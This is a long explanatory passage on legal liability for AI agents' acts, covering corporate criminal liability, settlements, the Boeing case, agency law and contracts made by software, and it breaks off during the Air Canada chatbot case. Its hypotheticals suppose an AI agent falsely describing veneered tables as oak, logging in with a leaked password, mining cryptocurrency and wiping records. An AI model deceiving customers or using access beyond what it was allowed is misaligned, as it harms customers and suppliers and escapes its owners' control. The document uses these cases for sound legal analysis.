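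This makes the furniture retailer liable for the sales assistant's fraud. The retailer remains liable even though the assistant wanted a bonus, because he could earn it only by increasing the retailer's sales. The Home Office uses almost the same example, of a salesperson on commission.

The section 199 offence covers only listed crimes, mainly fraud, false accounting and cheating the tax authorities. Using a leaked password to enter a supplier's portal is primarily a computer misuse offence, which is not on the list. If a purchasing clerk at a large retailer told an AI agent to do that, the clerk would commit a crime. The retailer would not be guilty under section 250 or section 199, but it would be guilty in the United States.

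### Can an AI agent be an "associated person"?

The definition of an associated person looks broad enough at first to include an AI agent. It covers employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone who "otherwise performs services for or on behalf of" the organisation. Courts must consider all the circumstances, not just the formal relationship. An AI agent that talks to a retailer's customers is performing a service for the retailer in the ordinary sense of the words.

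But the Act applies this definition only to a *person*. In English statutes that word includes companies and other bodies of people, and nothing suggests that it includes software. The word "agent" does not cover software either. The Home Office explains that it typically means someone with authority to make contracts for the organisation, who in law must also be a person.

A court might read "person" broadly enough to include an AI agent to serve the Act's purpose, although courts are reluctant to do this in criminal statutes. Even then, the prosecution would fail on the requirement that the associated person commit a fraud offence. If nobody has been convicted of the fraud, the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt in the case against the company. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, so an AI agent cannot commit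 it. Calling the agent an associated person would therefore achieve nothing unless Parliament also changed what counts as the underlying crime.

The company that supplies the AI agent is a legal person, and it could be an associated person. The Home Office distinguishes services provided *to* an organisation, such as those of its outside lawyers, from services provided *on its behalf*. A developer that merely licenses software to the retailer is probably providing a service to it. A contractor that runs the retailer's whole sales chat is closer to acting on its behalf. If an engineer at the contractor deliberately made the agent lie to increase the retailer's sales, the retailer might have to show that it had taken reasonable care over the contractor, but its liability would again depend on a human being guilty.

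Prosecutors will therefore look for the person who approved or relied on what the AI produced. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) gives the example of a listed company that uses AI to draft an announcement before its half-year results. The draft describes an important project as a profitable contract. The finance director knows the other side has not yet signed, though it very probably will. He approves the text anyway, hoping to lift the share price and assuming he can blame the system if anyone complains. The deal then collapses.

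In WilmerHale's view, it would be largely irrelevant that the error came from the AI. Investigators would examine what the director knew when he approved the announcement. His prompts could show that he had asked for optimism, and his training records could show that he knew such systems make things up. Since it is enough to know that a statement *might* be untrue, someone who understands the risk and chooses not to check may have the necessary knowledge. The prosecution would still have to prove dishonesty, which depends on the standards of ordinary decent people. A manager who carelessly skims a draft and misses an error has not committed fraud.

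### When the fault lies in the management

Corporate manslaughter is the main English offence that does not require a guilty individual. Parliament created it after a series of disasters in which the identification doctrine protected large companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The prosecution of its operator, P&O, collapsed because no one senior enough to count as the company was personally guilty of manslaughter.

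Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation, and senior management's part must be a substantial element of the breach. The jury can consider the failings together without finding any one manager guilty. The court can impose an unlimited fine and order the organisation to correct the failure and publicise its conviction.

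This offence would have suited the Tempe case much better than any charge available to Polk. An English jury could have considered together that Uber removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's braking and left footage of its drivers unwatched. The prosecution would still have had to trace enough of this to senior management, which has proved difficult with large organisations. Most of the companies convicted under the Act have been small or medium-sized.

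Under the 2007 Act, it does not matter whether a person or a machine took the last step before the death. If a hospital company let an AI agent change patients' doses with no pharmacist checking, and a patient died, the question would be how the company's senior managers had organised the work. But the Act applies only to deaths, and there is no equivalent for a company whose badly managed AI agent deceives customers or breaks into computers.

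Section 250 may provide a second route after a death. According to a commentary published by the legal directory Chambers, a company is now guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if a senior manager responsible for safety is personally guilty of it. This route also requires a guilty individual, but that person no longer has to be near the top of the company.

### Company culture in Australia and company fines in Germany

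Australia's federal Criminal Code has the most direct alternative. When a crime requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can show that the company itself authorised or permitted the offence. For example, they can show that its "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to law-breaking, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. This culture includes the attitudes, policies and practices within the company or the relevant part of it.

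On this approach, the furniture retailer's own conduct could provide the guilty mind. If its managers set the AI agent a sales target, ignored complaints and had no rule about truthful descriptions, a prosecutor could argue that the company's culture led to deception. But the Code also requires that an employee, agent or officer of the company committed the forbidden act, and an AI agent may be none of these. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions even against companies staffed by humans, partly because culture is hard to prove. It's therefore uncertain how an Australian court would apply them to software.

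Germany imposes administrative fines on companies instead of convicting them. The authorities can fine a company if a person in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it, or if a manager's failure to supervise the business properly results in an employee's offence. The fine for a crime is normally capped at €10 million, but the authorities can raise it to take away whatever the company gained. In 2018 Volkswagen paid €1 billion over its diesel emissions, of which €5 million was punishment and the rest was its economic benefit from the breach.

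The German supervision offence seems promising for AI agents because it concerns the manager's poor oversight. A manager who gave an AI agent access to customers and never checked what it told them could have failed in that duty. But the rule requires an offence by somebody that proper supervision would have prevented, and it is debatable whether something done by software counts as one.

### When managers are guilty themselves

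A manager who orders a crime or knowingly helps with it is guilty in the ordinary way, whether or not the company is. Some English statutes extend liability to directors in other cases. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a director is guilty of a company's fraud if it happened with her "consent or connivance", meaning she agreed to it or knowingly let it happen. In health and safety law, a director's neglect is enough. The failure-to-prevent-fraud offence does not extend liability in this way, so a manager who merely ran poor anti-fraud procedures commits no crime under it.

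US federal law applies an unusually harsh rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, to a small group of offences. A manager can be guilty because he had the power to prevent or correct a violation and did not, even if he took no part in it and did not know about it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although the jury could not agree on a verdict for the company.

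The best-known case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found more when they returned some months later. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to people he trusted. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, although it accepted that a manager who was "powerless" to prevent the violation would have a defence.

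Managers convicted as responsible officers are sometimes jailed. After eggs from an Iowa company made thousands of people ill with salmonella in 2010, its owner Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran it, pleaded guilty as responsible officers and received three months in jail each. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. One judge in the majority voted to uphold them because he considered the DeCosters negligent. The dissenting judge thought that prison required a guilty mind, and he did not find one.

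Handing the work to an AI agent would probably not protect a manager under this doctrine. Park's trust in his subordinates did not prevent his conviction, and a food company's president who trusted an AI agent to schedule pest control would be in much the same position. The "powerless" defence might be harder for her to use, since she could have overruled the agent or switched it off.

Courts, however, apply the doctrine mainly to food, drug and environmental laws that protect the public from hazards it cannot detect. The food and drug offence is normally a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. A manager's position alone does not make them guilty of an offence that requires knowledge or intent, such as fraud or hacking. The furniture retailer's sales director is therefore not guilty of fraud just because she could have prevented the agent's false statements.

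### Crimes that need no guilty human

Nearly every route to convicting a company requires a human who committed the offence. Under the American rule that person can be any employee, under section 250 it must be a senior manager, and under section 199 it must be an associated person. When the retailer's AI agent began to say "oak" unprompted, no human lied, so the retailer did not commit fraud under any of these rules, even though the customers lost as much money as they would have if the director had planned it.

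This gives companies a bad incentive to leave chat transcripts unread. An employee who reads them may discover the lies, and the retailer could then be prosecuted if the employee lets them continue. The rule on wilful blindness removes the advantage of not reading them for a manager who already suspects the truth, but not for one who never considered the possibility.

Strict liability offences largely remove this incentive, and English consumer law has one that covers the oak tables example. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 makes it a crime for a trader to mislead consumers about a product in a way that is likely to affect what they buy, and the prosecution does not have to prove dishonesty. The retailer would have a defence, much like the one in the washing powder case, if it could show that it took all reasonable precautions and that the offence was due to a mistake,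 an accident, the fault of another person or some other cause beyond its control.

In 1971 Tesco could blame its shop manager because he was another person. An AI agent is not a person, so the furniture retailer could not use that part of the defence. It would have to argue that the agent's behaviour was a mistake, or that it was beyond the company's control even though the company had chosen the agent, set its goal and could have turned it off.

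## Why do firms usually settle instead of being convicted?

Under the US rule, the furniture retailer is guilty if even one junior assistant tells its AI agent to call veneered tables oak. A company with thousands of employees will eventually have one who commits a crime for its benefit, so federal prosecutors could probably convict most large companies of something, but they convict few. Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, and about two-thirds of those had fewer than 50 employees.

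Companies under investigation usually negotiate, and the result takes one of four forms, listed here from harshest to mildest:

- Guilty plea: the company admits the crime in court and has a conviction, usually in return for a lower fine or fewer charges.
- Deferred prosecution agreement: prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps its promises to pay and reform.
- Non-prosecution agreement: the company makes similar promises, but normally prosecutors never file a charge.
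- Declination: prosecutors close the case, though the company may have to give up what it gained from the crime.

A guilty plea is a settlement that is also a conviction, and it is the most common kind of resolution. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), by a law firm that negotiates these deals for companies, counts 74 public resolutions in 2025, of which only eight were deferred prosecution agreements and six were non-prosecution agreements. The firm's slides, *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026), show that the share of guilty pleas stayed between 73% and 77% from 2022 to 2025. So most companies that settle a federal criminal case are convicted, and those that avoid conviction tend to be large.

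### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

The company usually starts by hiring lawyers to investigate its staff. The lawyers read emails, interview employees and pass the facts to the prosecutors. The two sides then agree a statement of facts, in which the company admits what its employees did. They also negotiate the fine, compensation and changes to the company's compliance programme. Sometimes the company also has to pay for an independent monitor to check its progress.

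Prosecutors then file the charge and the agreement together, often on the same day, and the agreement runs for around three years. At the end they ask the judge to dismiss the charge. If they decide that the company has broken the agreement, they can take the company to trial and use its admissions in the statement of facts, which these agreements normally forbid it to contradict.

American judges have little say over the agreements that let firms avoid conviction. In 2015 Judge Richard Leon refused to approve one with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals and some of the employees involved still worked there. An appeals court overturned his decision the following year. English law allows such agreements only for organisations, and a judge must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable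 and proportionate.

### Why prosecutors offer deals

Federal prosecutors follow the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, which contains no presumption for or against charging a company and lists eleven factors to consider. Some concern the crime, such as how serious it was and how many managers took part. Others concern the company's behaviour, including its past record, its compliance programme, and whether it reported itself and cooperated. Most of the remaining factors concern whether prosecution would harm people who did nothing wrong, and whether civil penalties or prosecuting the guilty individuals would be enough.

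The concern about innocent people owes much to Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted it in June. The maximum fine was only $500,000, but a convicted firm could not audit companies listed on the stock exchange, and Andersen gave up that work within weeks. Clients had begun leaving even before the charge. Nearly all of Andersen's roughly 85,000 employees worldwide had to find another employer. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

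In January 2003 the deputy attorney general, Larry Thompson, issued an earlier version of the charging principles, *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* (Thompson, 2003). He told prosecutors that the company itself would face criminal charges in only a minority of cases. Deferred and non-prosecution agreements with large companies became common in the following years.

Andersen is a poor guide to what happens to most companies, though. An auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation and its licence, while a bank or a manufacturer has other assets to rely on. Gibson Dunn finds that every settlement worth $1 billion or more since 2022 has included a guilty plea. Companies such as TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 over failures to stop money laundering, are still in business.

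Prosecutors also need the companies' help. An outsider may never discover that employees lied to a regulator or bribed a foreign official, so the department rewards companies that come forward. Its Criminal Division revised its scheme in May 2025, and in March 2026 the department extended a version of it to almost all federal criminal cases, apart from antitrust. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) describes three tiers:

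- A company that reports itself, cooperates fully and puts things right gets a declination, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as widespread misconduct. It pays no fine but must give up its gains and compensate victims.
- A "near miss", such as a company that reported too late, gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no monitor. According to Particle.news' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*, the fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the sentencing guidelines.
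- In all other cases prosecutors decide the form and the price.

The first company to benefit was Balt, a French maker of medical devices. Prosecutors declined to charge it over alleged bribery and revealed an indictment of two individuals the same day, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). In July 2026 they declined to charge Campus Eye, an American company that ran billing for an eye clinic, and indicted its founder, according to Sidley's *DOJ Grants First Healthcare Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. In October, Extreme Networks became the first "near miss" because it had disclosed sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer too late for a declination.

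To earn full credit for cooperating, a company has to identify the people responsible, which gives it a reason to find someone to blame, preferably someone junior. When the Justice Department tightened this requirement in 2015, the deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, said she would not accept "the vice president in charge of going to jail". If the furniture retailer's AI agent began saying "oak" without being told to, no employee would be guilty, but the agent's log would show who last changed its instructions, and the retailer would have a reason to blame that person.

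### What a settlement is worth to the company

Suppose the furniture retailer is American and also furnishes federal offices. Prosecutors believe that the sales director and two of her staff told the AI agent to say "oak". All of these numbers are invented:

- The retailer has a 70% chance of conviction at trial.
- A conviction brings a $40 million fine.
- After a conviction there is a 50% chance that the government stops buying from the retailer, which would cost it $120 million in profit.
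- A trial costs $10 million in legal fees, win or lose.
- Prosecutors offer a deferred prosecution agreement with a $30 million fine. The reforms it requires would cost another $10 million.

A conviction would cost the retailer $40 million plus half of $120 million, or $100 million on average. With a 70% chance of conviction, going to trial costs an average of 0.7 × $100 million + $10 million = $80 million. The agreement costs $40 million, so the retailer should sign. It should sign even if it expects to win, as long as the chance of conviction is above 30%. At 30%, the two options cost the same, because 0.3 × $100 million + $10 million = $40 million.

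The government contracts are the main reason for the retailer to settle. Without them, a trial would cost 0.7 × $40 million + $10 million = $38 million, slightly less than the agreement, so the retailer might as well go to trial.

They also explain why the retailer would resist a guilty plea. A plea with the same fine and reforms would cost $40 million plus the 50% risk of losing the contracts, a total of $100 million, which is more than the cost of a trial. Prosecutors can't promise that the contracts will continue, because the agency that buys the furniture decides that. A small builder with no government customers and no licence to lose has much less reason to hold out for an agreement that avoids conviction.

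The deal suits the prosecutors too, because it guarantees them $30 million now. A trial would take years of work and bring in $28 million on average, given a 70% chance of a $40 million fine.

Agencies can exclude a company that has no conviction, so an agreement is worth less in practice than in this example. But directors worry about the worst outcome as well as the average, and the worst outcome here, a $170 million loss, gives them more reason to settle.

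### The sales director's choice

The sales director can't make the same calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she has a 50% chance of conviction at trial. Her risk is lower than the retailer's because a jury could convict the retailer if any one employee was guilty, but can convict her only if she was. If convicted, she would go to prison for four years. Prosecutors offer her two years if she pleads guilty.

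Whether she pleads guilty or goes to trial, her average time in prison is two years. But the plea guarantees prison and a criminal record, while the trial gives her an even chance of avoiding both. The retailer has a third option, which is to pay, promise to behave and keep a clean record. Federal prosecutors can also defer a case against an individual, but they rarely do. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) quotes a judge's finding that they diverted only 253 individual defendants in fiscal year 2012. One exception came in January 2026, when the Justice Department gave a deferred prosecution agreement to the chief executive of a technology contractor accused of fraud.

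Money helps the director less than it helps the company. The retailer pays its fine with its shareholders' money, and insurance may cover some of the civil claims that follow a disaster. Boeing, for instance, went to arbitration over insurance cover for the 2019 crash of one of its 737 MAX jets, according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*. Large companies usually also buy liability insurance for their executives. It often pays their lawyers until a court finds that they committed a deliberate crime, but it can't spare them a prison sentence if they are convicted. If anything, having her defence paid for gives the director one more reason to go to trial.

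Most individual defendants still plead guilty, because the evidence against them is usually strong and the discount for pleading is often larger than in this example. But when the evidence is weak, individuals and large companies respond differently. The retailer would pay to avoid even a 31% risk of conviction, while a person facing the same risk would often do better to go to trial. Prosecutors know this and may decide not to charge her at all.

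### How often do prosecutors charge individuals?

When large companies settle, prosecutors often charge no individuals. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who built his own database because no official one existed, counted 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with 104 of them, or 34%. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers. Of those sentenced, over 40% received no jail time, and the rest received 40 months on average.

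In the other two-thirds of agreements, the company paid and nobody faced charges. The best-known example is HSBC, which admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. It paid about $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors charged none of its staff. General Motors got the same kind of agreement after concealing a defect that killed over a hundred people, and again no employee faced charges. Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) argues that the company in such cases takes the blame for culprits who go free, the reverse of Elish's "moral crumple zone".

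Firms still settle with prosecutors. *DOJ Reaches Resolutions Totaling $600 Million With Chinese Online Marketplace* (Buretta, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes non-prosecution agreements with the online marketplace Alibaba and a payment company over sales of illegal medicines. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department charged neither the company nor any individual in the cases of Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, although prosecutors thought executives or managers had been involved.

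Convicted companies look quite different from those that settle. The Sentencing Commission's figures for fiscal year 2025, which leave out deferred and non-prosecution agreements, cover 110 organisations. Of these, 101 pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other nine. Only 7% were publicly traded. In 62% of cases, prosecutors had separately indicted at least one related individual. Of the individuals charged, 23% were owners of the organisation, 13% were board members and 10% were managers or supervisors. The median fine was $500,000, but a few very large fines raised the average to $38 million.

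The 62% and the 34% come from different periods, so they can only be compared roughly, but company size probably explains much of the gap. In a firm of twenty people, the owner gives the orders, signs the forms and keeps the profit, so a prosecutor who can prove the crime has usually found the person who committed it. In a firm of fifty thousand, one team writes a misleading report, another sends it and a third deals with the regulator, and each may have believed the others. As Garrett points out, the company may struggle to find out who did what even when it wants to. Prosecutors depend heavily on what the company's lawyers tell them, yet to convict a manager, a jury has to be sure what that manager knew.

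Small companies generally plead guilty, and their owners often face charges too. Large companies usually pay a settlement, often without being convicted, and in most of those cases prosecutors have charged no individuals. When they have, it has mostly been a mid-level employee. The very largest settlements of recent years, however, have included guilty pleas by the company or one of its affiliates.

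The Justice Department now says that individuals are its priority, and its Fraud Section's 2025 figures are consistent with that. The section, which handles many of the big white-collar cases, charged 265 individuals and brought 15 actions against companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*. Only two of those 15 were guilty pleas. Ten were deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements or declinations, and three were indictments, the section's first of companies in 15 years. Many of the 265 people had nothing to do with a large company, so the figure doesn't show that senior executives face a greater risk than before.

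### Boeing and its pilot

The Boeing case fits almost every part of this pattern. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Pilots did not know how far Boeing had changed it. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

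In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two of its employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a fine. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski report in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* that $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, because they attributed the misconduct to specific individuals and did not think it was pervasive.

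They charged only one of those individuals, Mark Forkner, who had been the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and had dealt with the FAA over training. The agency had asked for only a short computer course, while simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane. Forkner had messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly misled the regulators. He faced four counts of wire fraud and a theoretical maximum of 80 years in prison.

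In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner after less than two hours of deliberation, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes to MCAS. One juror described a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

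A company can only be guilty through somebody, yet Boeing admitted the deception and Forkner was acquitted. The outcomes differ because Boeing made its admission in a contract, which no jury tested, while prosecutors had to prove the deception at Forkner's trial and couldn't. The acquittal shows how little a company's admission helps to convict the people it describes. It doesn't show that nobody at Boeing was guilty, because the jurors judged only one man on four counts.

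Two days before Boeing's agreement was due to end in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of how the government would choose a monitor.

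At this point the government had a signed confession and a trial date. In May 2025 it instead signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay or spend a further $1.1 billion on a fine, the victims' families and safety. Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors argued a trial might end in an acquittal and spare Boeing any further punishment. This is the reasoning from the furniture example, seen from the government's side. It is less convincing here because Boeing had promised not to dispute the facts it had admitted, so an acquittal was probably less likely than usual.

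O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. A lawyer for some of the families, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), said the judge had done so reluctantly and called the dismissal clearly contrary to the public interest. The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) rejected their challenge. The court held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly, and that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether dropping the case was a good decision. It refused a rehearing in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Neither Boeing nor anyone who worked there has been convicted over the 737 MAX, despite 346 deaths, an admission and a broken agreement.

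In England in 2017, a Tesco subsidiary accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and a £129 million fine for overstating its profits. Three former executives stood trial over the same events, and all three were acquitted.

### Do settlements deter crime?

The strongest argument for settlements is that they encourage firms to report their own crimes. Balt and Campus Eye reported themselves, which they might not have done if they had expected to be convicted. A conviction also doesn't necessarily lead to more reform. In fiscal year 2025, judges ordered only 16% of convicted organisations to set up a compliance programme, whereas such a programme is a standard part of a deferred prosecution agreement.

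Critics reply that the promises are often vague and that companies break them. *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that 15% of the department's agreements with large corporations involve repeat offenders. Garrett's book *Too Big to Jail* concluded that deferred prosecutions had been ineffective on the whole, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Werle (2019) proposed banning non-prosecution agreements with companies and giving judges more power over deferred prosecution agreements.

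The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because a company with 100,000 employees has many more chances to offend than a company with 50, regardless of how its last case ended. A fair test would compare large companies that settled with similar ones that were convicted, but this is difficult because prosecutors choose which companies can settle.

Settlement payments may also fail to deter fraud, because some frauds go undetected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one fraud in four is discovered. The furniture retailer's $40 million agreement then costs it $10 million on average for each fraud, so a fraud that earns $15 million is still worth committing. Prosecutors could correct this with a much larger fine, but the shareholders would pay it, and the sales director might have left with her bonus years before. A one-in-four chance of prison would probably worry her more.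 The Justice Department likewise says that holding individuals liable "may provide the strongest deterrent against future corporate wrongdoing".

Garrett agrees that prosecutors should charge more individuals but does not think this can replace cases against companies. If the sales director goes to prison but the retailer keeps its sales targets and bonuses and still doesn't read its chat logs, her successor will be under the same pressure to sell tables.

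## In law, whose act is it when an AI agent acts?

A court normally has to find that the defendant did something before it asks what the defendant knew or intended. That is hard when the shop owner's AI agent logs in to her supplier's portal while she is serving a customer, because no human typed the password. A court can treat the AI agent like an employee, whose acts the law often attributes to the employer, or like a tool, in which case the person using it is the one who acted. So far courts have mostly treated it as a tool.

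### How one person's acts bind another

Agency law determines when one person's acts count as another's. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Judges don't have to follow it but often do. English law is similar on the points below.

A legal agency relationship forms when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. They don't need a written contract or payment. A friend who agrees to sell your car is your legal agent. Control means the principal can give instructions during the work, even if she rarely does. The legal agent owes her loyalty, so he may not take a secret commission from the people he deals with.

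Suppose the shop owner employs a buyer called Dan instead of renting an AI agent, and tells him to spend no more than $500 on any order. Four rules determine which of his acts she has to answer for:

- Actual authority: Dan orders $400 of lamps. He reasonably believes, from what she told him, that she wants him to do this, so she must pay.
- Apparent authority: the owner has told a supplier that Dan does all her buying, without mentioning the limit. He orders $2,000 of chairs. He has disobeyed her, but her own words led the supplier to believe that he could place the order, so she must pay.
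- Scope of employment: while driving to collect the chairs, Dan carelessly hits a cyclist. The owner must compensate the cyclist because Dan was doing his job. She would normally owe nothing if he had taken the van to the beach for the weekend.
- Ratification: Dan orders a $3,000 coffee machine in the shop's name from a dealer who has never heard of the owner. If she learns the facts and keeps the machine, the order becomes hers, as if she had authorised it from the start.

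The law also generally treats a principal as knowing what her legal agent learns in the course of his work. If the supplier warns Dan that the lamps are a fire risk, the owner can't usually claim later that nobody told her.

### Why a program is a tool and not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, both the principal and the legal agent must be legal persons, which rules out software. Its commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty tool. In a 2007 tax case about insurance software, the High Court in London similarly held that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law.

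American courts were applying this idea to computers half a century ago. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer mistakenly reinstated a driver's lapsed policy so that it covered the day he had killed a pedestrian. The insurer blamed the computer, but a federal appeals court held the company to the policy, reasoning that the computer had only followed the directions of the people who programmed it.

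The tool rule can be harsher on the user than the rules for employees. Dan leaves the scope of his employment if he takes the van to the beach, but a tool has no private business. The rule can also be more lenient. The owner pays for Dan's careless driving even if she did nothing wrong, whereas someone whose ladder collapses on a customer normally pays only if she was careless about the ladder. Treating an AI agent as a tool therefore makes its act the user's but doesn't show that the user was at fault. A victim may still have to prove that the user was careless, and a prosecutor that she had the guilty mind the crime requires.

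### Should courts treat AI agents like employees anyway?

An AI agent is much more like Dan than like a ladder, because it takes instructions in plain English, decides how to carry them out and deals with strangers along the way. Agency law developed for people who delegate work they can't watch, and courts could borrow its rules without pretending that software is a person.

One reason to make business owners liable without fault for their AI agents, as they are for their employees, is to avoid rewarding them for replacing staff with software. Suppose Dan, an employee, carelessly wipes a supplier's order records while logged in to its system. The owner has to pay. If an AI agent wipes the same records, and the owner took reasonable care in choosing and supervising it, the supplier may get nothing from her.

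Agency law also offers a sensible way to read vague instructions, by asking how a reasonable employee would have understood them. When the owner said "whatever it takes", a reasonable buyer would normally not have thought she wanted him to use a leaked password, because employees should assume that their employer wants them to obey the law. But he might have thought so if she had praised him for doing the same thing last month. A court could apply this test to an AI agent's instructions without having to decide what the software "believed".

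The analogy fails in several places, though. The AI agent has not agreed to anything, so it owes the owner no loyalty. If Dan steers orders towards a supplier who is bribing him, the owner can sue him and claim the bribe. If an AI agent favours sellers who pay its developer, she has to rely on consumer law and on a contract that the developer probably wrote.

An AI agent also has no assets. The cyclist can sue Dan as well as the shop, and the owner can in principle recover from Dan what his carelessness cost her, but neither could recover money from an AI agent.

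An AI agent also has no reason to fear punishment. Dan might refuse to use the leaked password because he could lose his job or go to prison. Agency law supports him, since a legal agent has no duty to obey an unlawful order. AI agents sometimes refuse too, because developers train them to, but if that training fails, the AI agent has no fear of the consequences to stop it.

Even Dan's beach trip has no good equivalent for an AI agent. Whether Dan left the scope of his employment depends on whether he was serving any purpose of the owner's. If the shop's AI agent started mining cryptocurrency on the shop's computers, a court would have to either hold that everything the agent did was within the scope of its work or invent a different test.

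Apparent authority applies most easily to AI agents, because it depends on what the principal led an outsider to believe. Rules that depend on the legal agent's own belief, purpose or guilt, including the US rule on corporate crime, are the hardest to apply.

### Contracts that no human has read

American legislators dealt with part of the problem for contracts before modern AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) is a model law that every state has adopted except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew the terms.

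In their comments, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might produce programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) stops courts from rejecting a contract just because electronic agents made it, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves other law, mostly state law, to determine when an action is attributable.

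If the shop owner asks her AI agent for 50 lamps and it orders 500 from a supplier's automatic ordering system, she probably has a contract for 500. The Uniform Act's protection for mistakes covers a person who makes an error while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, such as typing an extra zero on a website that has no confirmation page. Here her own software made the mistake, so she would have to use the ordinary law of mistake, which would help her mainly if the supplier knew or should have known that the order was wrong.

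But the supplier also acts through software, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The best-known answer comes from the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake.

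The Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer had in mind from when he wrote the program until the trades, because the program could only do what he had designed it to do. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for when market data was missing. The majority found that he had not meant to exploit anyone's mistake, and B2C2 won. This method suits a program with fixed rules, but it is much less useful for an AI agent built on a general model, whose developers never considered the particular transaction.

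### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that he could book at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that said the discount could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the discount.

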